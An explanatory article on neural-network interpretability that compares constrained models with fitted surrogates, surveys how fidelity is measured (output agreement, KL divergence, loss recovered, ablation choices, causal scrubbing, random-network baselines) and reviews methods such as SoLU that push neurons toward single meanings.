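# What is lost when AI models are constrained or simplified so that people can understand them

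## What it means to make a model legible, and what can be lost

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's numerical values, often billions of them, and ordinary training doesn't reward values that a person could follow. To get something more legible, researchers can either train a network under a restriction that makes it easier to read, or leave the network as it is and fit a simpler model to it. Something may be lost either way, and what is lost depends on the method.

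### How a transformer computes

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a channel that all parts of the network share: each part takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. With h for the vector, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

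h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each layer only adds to the token's vector, the final vector is the starting vector plus the layers' contributions, and an analyst can ask how much each part contributed.

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The head compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to that token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies the list by a second matrix to return it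 to the original length.

The numbers in all these matrices are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input, such as the contents of the residual stream at layer 10 or the value of one neuron. A network can have very few nonzero weights and still produce dense activations, so restricting the weights does not restrict the activations.

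### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Many neurons in such a network are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. This makes it hard to read the network neuron by neuron, which would otherwise be the obvious approach. A monosemantic neuron, which responds to a single concept, is easier to interpret. If a neuron took a high value whenever the text mentioned the colour blue, stayed near zero otherwise, and pushed the output toward blue things when someone raised its value by hand, a reader could label it "blue".

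Researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that represents some property of the input. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The layer has too few directions at right angles to give each feature its own, so features lie at nearly right angles and share neurons. Individual entries in the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because no operation there singles them out. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would change every entry but leave the computation the same.

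Barez and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and the usual extraction methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. A constraint aimed at superposition could therefore make a model perform worse and still leave its neurons polysemantic for some other reason.

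Even if every feature were labelled correctly, we would still have to work out how the network computes with them. In an ordinary dense network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from nearly every entry of the residual stream. A circuit, the subset of parts and connections that carries out one behaviour, can therefore include much of the network.

### Changing the model, or modelling it

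A legibility constraint is a restriction that people place on a model so that they can understand it. If developers impose one on the network itself, for example by requiring most weights to be zero, they get a constrained model. Its weights and mistakes differ from those of the network that unrestricted training would have produced, even if developers made it by fine-tuning a finished network under the constraint.

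A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate all or part of an existing network, the original model. A decision tree fitted to a network's answers is a surrogate for the whole network. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few features, and transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation, are surrogates for part of it. Researchers can also splice a partial surrogate into the original to make a replacement model. The original does not change, and it is usually still the model people deploy.

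The concerns differ depending on whether developers explain an existing model or constrain the model itself to make it understandable. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, a philosophical paper on trade-offs in machine learning, points out that many explanations fitted to an existing model do not restrict it, so they do not reduce its accuracy. The concern is then whether the explanation is reliable. When developers deploy a constrained model, people use the same model they read, so they need only ask whether it performs well enough. The difficult case for safety is when people study a constrained model to draw conclusions about an unconstrained one. They then need to show that the constrained model faithfully represents the other, which they cannot do by measuring performance alone.

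### Three losses, with two sorting programs

Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. Insertion sort goes through the list item by item and inserts each one into its place among those already sorted. Both return the same answer for any list of numbers. Suppose merge sort is the original and insertion sort is the surrogate, which is easier to explain.

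A capability penalty is the loss of task performance that a legibility constraint causes, or the extra compute needed to avoid that loss. For example, developers who choose insertion sort over merge sort because they can read it get slower sorting on long lists. Doubling the length of a long list roughly doubles the work for merge sort and quadruples it for insertion sort.

Behavioural fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's on a stated set of inputs. Here the match is perfect. But if the surrogate swapped records with equal keys where the original keeps their order, a test would detect the difference only if it included lists with ties. A claim of fidelity therefore has to state which inputs it covers.

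Mechanistic faithfulness is whether the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. Insertion sort lacks it completely. Someone who had read only the insertion sort could predict every output of the original, but would misjudge its running time and not know which line to edit to change its behaviour. Losses of behavioural fidelity and of mechanistic faithfulness both count as fidelity losses.

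*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, uses sorting algorithms to raise the worry that a surrogate for part of a neural network may produce the same outputs by a different method. Olah adds that two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same program, and that surrogates that imitate a network one layer at a time are under similar pressure. Such surrogates can still differ from the original. In Olah's example, the original computes absolute values, and a surrogate fitted to data in which one point keeps recurring acquires a unit that fires only for that point, although the original does not treat the point differently from any other.

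Measurements on trained models also show that these properties are distinct. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to regression networks and found that a surrogate could closely match a network's outputs yet miss the network's gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases, a high-fidelity surrogate did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. This can happen because a fidelity score mostly reflects agreement on the large, easy variation in the outputs, while the network's advantage may lie in the small remainder.

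Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much each deletion changed the answer. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.718 for their predictions but 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. All eleven are full language models, so no legibility constraint caused this gap. Part of the gap also comes from pooling the questions, since it reversed on those that both models answered correctly. And the test shows which sentences affect the answer, but not the internal steps that produce it.

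### What the fitting procedure rewards

Methods for fitting surrogates mostly follow one template. With f for the original, g for the surrogate, L for the mismatch between them and Ω for the surrogate's complexity, the task is to choose the g that minimizes

L(f, g) + λΩ(g)

The number λ sets the rate of exchange, and a large λ buys simplicity at the expense of agreement. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give this general form. A well-known instance is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain single predictions of any classifier. Their version has no λ, and it adds a term π that gives more weight to inputs near the input x under study:

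L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The simple model g only has to agree with the original model f near the input x. For a text classifier, LIME deletes random words from the document, records the classifier's output on each altered copy, and fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from the words that remain. Ω, the measure of g's complexity, might be the depth of a decision tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the explanation at K words by setting Ω to zero up to that limit and to infinity beyond it.

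LIME's explanations can be useful. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's short word lists revealed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the model completely, and that a poor vocabulary can rule out any explanation at all. For example, a list of which patches of a picture are present cannot explain why a model classes sepia-toned photographs as retro.

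In LIME, L compares only the outputs of f and its explanation. If f were merge sort, insertion sort would score a perfect L of zero. If Ω measured program length, insertion sort would also score better than merge sort itself, because it is shorter. The complexity term therefore favours a simpler mechanism wherever one produces the same outputs. Olah's toy surrogate went wrong in the same way. Its memorizing unit appeared only when a data point was repeated and active units were penalized, because one dedicated unit handles the point more sparsely than three general ones.

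A simplified model can match the original's answers exactly and still compute them differently. Vidal and Ferry describe "born-again trees", which compress a random forest (many decision trees that vote) into a single tree that provably gives the same answer on every possible input. The single tree doesn't count votes, so it doesn't show how the forest reaches its answers. Exact matching also takes a lot of computation, since even checking that one tree matches a forest is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

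### The price of a constraint

For constrained models there is a more developed theory, and it is about accuracy. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, look for the model m with the lowest error c(m) among those whose interpretability loss ℒ(m) stays within a limit ℓ:

minimize c(m) subject to ℒ(m) ≤ ℓ

Solving this for every ℓ gives a curve of the lowest error possible at each level of legibility, and the loss from making a model more legible is the rise in error along that curve. A toy example estimates a child's age from height and weight. The mean squared error is 0.25 with both variables, 0.42 with the better single variable, and 2.04 with neither. If legible means "few variables", going from two to one raises the error by 0.17.

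Counting variables is only one choice of ℒ, and the accuracy lost depends on which is chosen. In the best two-variable model, weight has a negative coefficient, although heavier children are on the whole older. With that coefficient alone, the model has an error of 4.74, worse than no model at all. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore treat a model as built up one coefficient at a time, and define ℒ as the sum of the errors at every stage, with an adjustable balance between early and late stages. Choosing the best possible first step and then adding the best second one gives a final error of 0.39 instead of 0.25.

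Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, study interpretability without defining it. They take the set of classifiers that a learning method can choose from, assume someone has marked a subset as interpretable, and ask how the error changes when the method must choose from that subset. Error on new cases has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the set. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse one, which happens because the training data are a limited sample.

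A constraint can reduce estimation error, because a smaller set of models has fewer ways to fit random quirks of the sample, but it can never reduce approximation error, because the best model in a subset is never better than the best model in the full set. The standard bound on estimation error grows roughly as √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest collection of inputs that models in the set can label in every possible way. A subset's d is never larger than the full set's.

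The constraint's effect on accuracy depends on whether approximation error rises more than estimation error falls. When m far exceeds d, estimation error is small with or without the constraint, so the constraint lowers accuracy by about as much as the best interpretable classifier falls short of the best overall. When data are scarcer, estimation error can fall more than approximation error rises, and the constrained model is then more accurate because it overfits less.

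Requiring a legible model can also make learning computationally harder. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. People can read such a rule, but finding one that fits the data is intractable in general, even when a perfect one exists (unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal). The problem becomes feasible if the learner may instead answer with a long chain of three-way conditions, drawn from (2n)³ candidates for n variables, but that answer is hard to read.

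This model of learning is very simplified. It assumes two classes, a yes-or-no verdict on interpretability, and exact minimization of training error, which is not how anyone trains a language model. But it is enough to refute the idea that making a model legible must always reduce its accuracy. Fazelpour restates the condition in terms of sets, with accuracy lost only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. For many tasks, a great many models reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features and structures. Vidal and Ferry discuss this as the Rashomon effect, a name given by the statistician Leo Breiman.

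The Rashomon effect helps someone who wants a legible model to deploy, since it improves the odds that one of the accurate models is legible. But if many different models get the answers right, each in its own way, then a legible one among them is weak evidence about how an existing network works. Both formal accounts score a model against the data, without comparing it to the original. Merge sort and insertion sort work differently, but each would have an error of zero, so by this measure nothing is lost by swapping one for the other. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that an approximation almost as accurate as the original may behave very differently on some inputs.

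## How fidelity is measured

Researchers measure fidelity by running a surrogate and its original on the same inputs and scoring how closely they match. The measures below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The weak ones compare only the two models' outputs, so insertion sort would score perfectly as a surrogate for merge sort, even though it sorts by different steps. The strongest test whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens when researchers change the original's activations while it runs.

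### Comparing outputs

Top-choice agreement is the share of inputs on which the original model and the surrogate rank the same answer first. It ignores all other differences between their output probabilities. If the original gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and the surrogate gives it 0.35, with the rest spread over hundreds of other tokens, the two still agree. A surrogate that never produces a harmful reply can also score 100%, even if the original has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one.

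People who work on language models more often use cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in a text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To score a surrogate for part of a network, researchers run the replacement model on ordinary text and record the rise in loss:

ΔH = H* − H_orig

H_orig is the original model's loss and H* is the replacement model's. The loss is computed by comparing a model's predictions with the text, so better predictions on some tokens can offset worse ones on others. ΔH can therefore be zero even when the two models' predictions differ on most tokens.

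KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the models with each other instead. If P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the replacement model give to token t, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so errors on different tokens of a text can't cancel. But rare outputs contribute little to it. If a harmful token has probability 0.001 in the original model and 0.00001 in the replacement, its term in the sum is less than 0.005 nats. Researchers also usually average KL over many texts, so a large divergence on a handful of them has little effect on the average.

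### Variance explained and the linearity score

When a surrogate reconstructs a layer's activations, researchers can compare the vectors directly. With x for the original's activation vector, x̂ for the reconstruction and E for the average over inputs,

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a surrogate that always returns the average activation scores 0. The score takes little compute, but it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much later layers use that direction.

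A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the surrogate's parts correspond to anything in the original. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the sparse autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

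Eshbaugh's linearity score applies the same formula to a regression network's outputs. If f is the network and g the linear model that best imitates it,

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, and a linear regression fitted directly to the data explained 78%. The linear surrogate matched the network closely (λ = 0.92) but explained only 67% of the variance in actual costs.

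Regression already finds the linear model that fits the costs best, so no linear surrogate could have kept the network's lead. That lead lay in the 8% of output variance that the surrogate left out. The further drop from 78% to 67% is more surprising, because if the network's errors had no linear trend in the inputs, its best linear surrogate would be the same model as the regression. This drop probably reflects a bias in this network, or the way Eshbaugh sampled the data, and need not recur elsewhere.

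### Comparing slopes

Two functions can agree at every tested point and still respond differently when the input changes slightly. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define an "explanation gap" that compares gradients, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Researchers also measure the fidelity of saliency maps, which show which pixels matter to an image classifier f. A raw gradient map looks grainy, so popular methods smooth it. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. The smoothed map describes a smoother function f̃, which is an implicit surrogate for f.

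Since f̃ is only implicit, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from how much a method changes the map's average spatial frequency, a measure of its fine detail. For a small image classifier with ReLU units, the raw map's average frequency was 0.390 (in units of 10⁻⁴). SmoothGrad lowered it by 0.104, while another method, integrated gradients, changed it by only 0.007. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained a network with a smoothed version of ReLU. Its raw map had an average frequency of 0.202 and no gap, since a raw gradient involves no surrogate. But that network is a constrained model, and its cleaner map is not direct evidence about the ReLU network.

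The estimate is cruder than the definition because two maps with the same mix of fine and coarse detail have an estimated gap of zero even if they highlight different pixels. The gap also depends on the dataset, so comparing gaps across datasets requires normalizing them first.

### Loss recovered, and the baseline behind it

A rise in loss of 0.4 nats is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often rescale it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, use

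loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H₀ is the loss when they replace the layer's activations with zeros. Suppose the original's loss is 2.0 nats, the loss with the layer zeroed is 10, and the loss with the surrogate inserted is 2.4. Then loss recovered is (2.4 − 10) / (2.0 − 10), or 95%.

Perplexity has risen by about half, from about 7.4 to 11.0, in what sounds like a nearly perfect copy. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

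The score is high because the baseline is bad. A model guessing uniformly among 22,000 tokens would have a loss of 10 nats, and almost any surrogate improves on that. If the baseline were instead the loss with the layer's average activation inserted, and that loss were 4 nats, the same surrogate would recover 80%. With a baseline of 3 nats, it would recover 60%.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, raises this objection to its own result. The largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, measured against a baseline that sets the activations to zero, but inserting it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

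This second figure, the pretraining-compute equivalent, is the training compute at which models of the same family would reach a loss of H*. Researchers read it from a curve of loss against compute for that family. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, for example, the rise from 2.0 to 2.4 nats would be equivalent to training with about one thirty-eighth of the compute. The measure needs no arbitrary baseline, but it only converts H* into another unit, and two models with the same loss can be good at different things.

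A lookup table could do well on all these measures. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own entry, and so reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature. It would recover 100% of the loss without explaining anything. They therefore call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder.

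### Agreement under ablation

To test a claim about internal steps, researchers have to interfere with them. If they think a circuit carries out some behaviour, they ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. They must then decide what to put in place of the activations they remove. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), write the usual options as follows, with A(x) for a component's activation on input x and X′ for an input drawn at random:

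zero ablation: A = 0

mean ablation: A = E[A(X′)]

resample ablation: A = A(X′)

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, show how much depends on such choices. They retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that handles sentences in which, say, John and Mary go to a shop and John buys flowers for someone. The model should answer "Mary". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities, and the test measures how much of the gap between the two names' logits the circuit preserves:

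100 × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

M is the full model, and F is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. The researchers who found the circuit had reported 87%, using mean ablation on whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, which matches the original hypothesis better, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit separated the names more sharply than the full model did. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher figures than averaging before taking the percentage. Some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be near 100% even when the circuit behaves nothing like the model on many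 prompts.

Part of the disagreement arises because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens. Because positions are the same for every input, resampling leaves them intact and the connection looks dispensable, whereas zeroing removes them and makes it look essential. Three automatic circuit-finding methods did not fully recover the "true" circuit when it was defined by zero ablation, but all three recovered it perfectly when it was defined by resampling. The choice of ablation also matters in GPT-2. A circuit found with zero ablation includes whatever makes the model predict a name next, while mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that in place and isolates the choice of name.

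Resampling is a reasonable choice because zeroing a module can hide its importance. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a model in which module M3 takes over whenever M2 is switched off. Zeroing M2 activates M3, so M2 appears to do nothing. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input leaves M3 inactive and supplies wrong information, so performance drops. Li and Janson prefer to replace the activation with the constant that increases the loss least. They find smaller circuits with lower loss this way than with earlier ablation methods.

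Fidelity measurements can depend heavily on simple implementation details. A transformer multiplies its attention heads' outputs by a matrix that mixes them before they reach the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing values after this mixing with zeroing a head's output before it, which is the correct way to remove a single head. On a copying task, the heads' measured effects under the two procedures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

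### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary circuit tests don't alter the circuit itself. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, is more demanding because it also tests what each part of the circuit is supposed to compute. For example, suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher might hypothesize that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant.

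If so, on the input (5, 6, 7) the researcher can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C can take its activation from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making every replacement the hypothesis permits and choosing the input for each one at random. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that this amounts to intervening on every connection in the network. The researcher then compares the scrubbed network's average loss with the original's. The result is usually given as a percentage, where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers.

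Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and the most detailed one recovered 72%. Here too, the baseline is weak, which makes the percentages look high. The hypothesis that recovered 72% had a loss of 1.22 nats. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of 0.57 nats.

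They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding the token that followed the current one earlier. In a two-layer model, the simple version recovered only 35%. After several additions, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, the account recovered 86%. Comparing outputs alone would not have shown how incomplete the simple version was.

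A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, a hypothesis that names the wrong one permits the same replacements and gets the same score. A hypothesis can also leave out a part of the network that suppresses a rule of thumb. On data where the rule works, removing that part improves performance, which can hide other omissions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests. The strictest is full causal abstraction, in which the explanation and the network must continue to match when researchers intervene on both.

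Few explanations have convincingly passed even the permissive test, although explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic held up well. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who helped develop the method, later wrote that in his view nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. He now recommends judging tools that use a model's internals by how well they do on practical tasks.

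### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts all these measures into one framework. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics duly found brain regions that predicted the emotions shown. The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers causal queries about a network, such as "what would the output be if this activation had the value v?" Whoever evaluates an explanation has to choose a distribution μ over queries, a set ℰ of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

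L_μ(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D(q(𝒞), S_e(q)) ]

where 𝒞 is the network together with the inputs of interest, q(𝒞) is the true answer to query q, and S_e(q) is the answer that e gives. If even the best explanation in ℰ has a large error, ℰ is too simple for the network.

In these terms, each way of ablating the network is a different choice of queries, so the same GPT-2 circuit could score 87% when researchers ablated whole heads and more than 100% when they ablated individual connections. Queries can also concern the prompt. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

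A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. *Dead Salmons* gives a small example of a task that isn't identifiable. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is "A or B". The output is still right if you zero everything outside the circuit {A}. The same is true for {B} and for {A, B}. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two explanations, since {A} and {B} are the same size.

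An extra query can tell the candidate explanations apart. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but someone who believes that only B matters predicts 0. Someone who believes that only A matters makes the same mistake when B is set to 1 instead. Only the circuit with both nodes answers every query correctly. As long as some explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

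The problem extends beyond contrived examples. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network under intervention. This is similar to the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data, except that here many explanations fit the same model. A surrogate that passes every test may therefore be only one of several incompatible accounts that would.

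*Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every surviving explanation in such cases. It argues that even someone who believes a network runs one particular algorithm still needs evidence that singles that algorithm out. Under the paper's framework, researchers can still choose queries that favour their preferred explanation, but they must state the choice.

### Testing against random networks

A weak baseline can make an explanation look like a discovery when there was nothing to discover. The remedy in *Dead Salmons* is to apply the same method to B copies of the network with randomized weights and compute

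p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models that predict some property of the input from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, an early language model, probes did far better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive. But the test could not distinguish BERT from 100 randomized copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Random layers scramble the input without destroying all the information in it, so a probe can often recover a property that the network never learned to compute.

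Some probing results pass the test. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. When the layers above the embeddings were randomized, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did clearly better than the randomized ones, which is evidence that the model adds some spatial structure to what is in the embeddings.

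Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders by holding some of their parts at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They were not entirely random, since in one version each feature's direction could tilt up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough to point partly towards a real feature. Still, because the gap is only 0.03, a high interpretability score is very little evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the original model uses.

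## Penalties that push each neuron to one meaning

The most direct way to constrain a network so that people can understand it is to train each neuron to respond to only one thing. Researchers have tried this with new activation functions, extra terms in the training loss, and layers that switch on only a few of their neurons at a time. Each method constrains the model, so the main question is how much performance the model loses.

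### Why sharing a neuron pays

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is 0. The next layer estimates all three values, and we add up the squared errors.

A monosemantic layer gives one neuron to x₁ and one to x₂, and drops x₃. The recovered value of x₃ is always 0, so the expected error is

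E[x₃²] = p × ∫₀¹ x² dx = p/3

Alternatively, x₂ and x₃ can share a neuron h with opposite signs. The neuron may go negative here, and the ReLUs come at the readout:

h = x₂ − x₃, x̂₂ = ReLU(h), x̂₃ = ReLU(−h)

The readout is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². For example, if x₂ = 0.9 and x₃ = 0.3, then h = 0.6 and the readouts are 0.6 and 0. Both are off by 0.3, the smaller of the two feature values. The mean square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, so the expected squared error, summed over both readouts, is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

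The monosemantic layer's error is therefore 1/p times as large. At p = 0.05, it is 20 times as large (0.0167 compared with 0.00083). The ratio grows as features become rarer and falls to 1 at p = 1. The difference also disappears if the layer has a third neuron, so forbidding superposition means accepting either a larger error or a wider layer.

### SoLU and the layer-normalization loophole

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried to discourage superposition by changing the MLP's activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

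SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, with most of the weight on the largest. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). It therefore weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature on a single neuron.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by following the SoLU with a layer normalization, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With this addition, models of 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

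To measure legibility, some of the researchers looked at passages where a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They took a minute or two to decide whether a single idea explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% in ordinary models to about 60% in SoLU models, but at 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU accounts for only part of the gain.

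The normalization also let superposition back in. Dividing by the standard deviation removes a vector's overall scale, so a vector and a copy one-tenth its size come out the same. If a spread-out pattern is the only thing active, SoLU shrinks it and the normalization enlarges it again. The denominator of the softmax in fact cancels completely:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × eˣ)

Large entries still outweigh small ones within the same vector. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that the model has two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread across neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Far more of the neuron's weak activations were unrelated to either word after the normalization than before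 it. This check was informal and not blinded, but it fits with performance returning once superposition was possible again.

The researchers had judged neurons by their activations before the normalization, but the rest of the network receives the activations after it, so the neurons looked cleaner than the signals the network used. A penalty on one part of a network can move complexity to another part, where people may not look for it. Leakage in concept bottleneck models, where information gets past the named concepts, is a similar problem. Barez and colleagues see the SoLU result as a reason to constrain the whole network instead, for example by setting most weights to zero. However, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found that only some of the units they checked in such networks were exactly monosemantic.

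Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their legibility test too. It tests only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly, and they came to doubt that this predicts much about its weaker activations, especially in models designed to give strong activations a single meaning.

### Equal loss, different legibility

Making neurons monosemantic need not reduce performance if there are enough of them. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks on features distributed as in the example above. There were 512 features, each active one time in 64, and a fixed random matrix compressed them into 64 input numbers. The network had to recover all 512 values using one layer of ReLU neurons. Because the researchers had generated the features, they could count how many each neuron responded to.

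Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates, but they had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and a negative one keeps the neuron off until its input passes a threshold, which filters out faint interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases around −1 and let them shrink until the neurons began to fire. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate the researchers tried, with about the same loss. They also tried an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the activations to the loss. At best, it made neurons about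 as monosemantic, but with a higher loss on the task.

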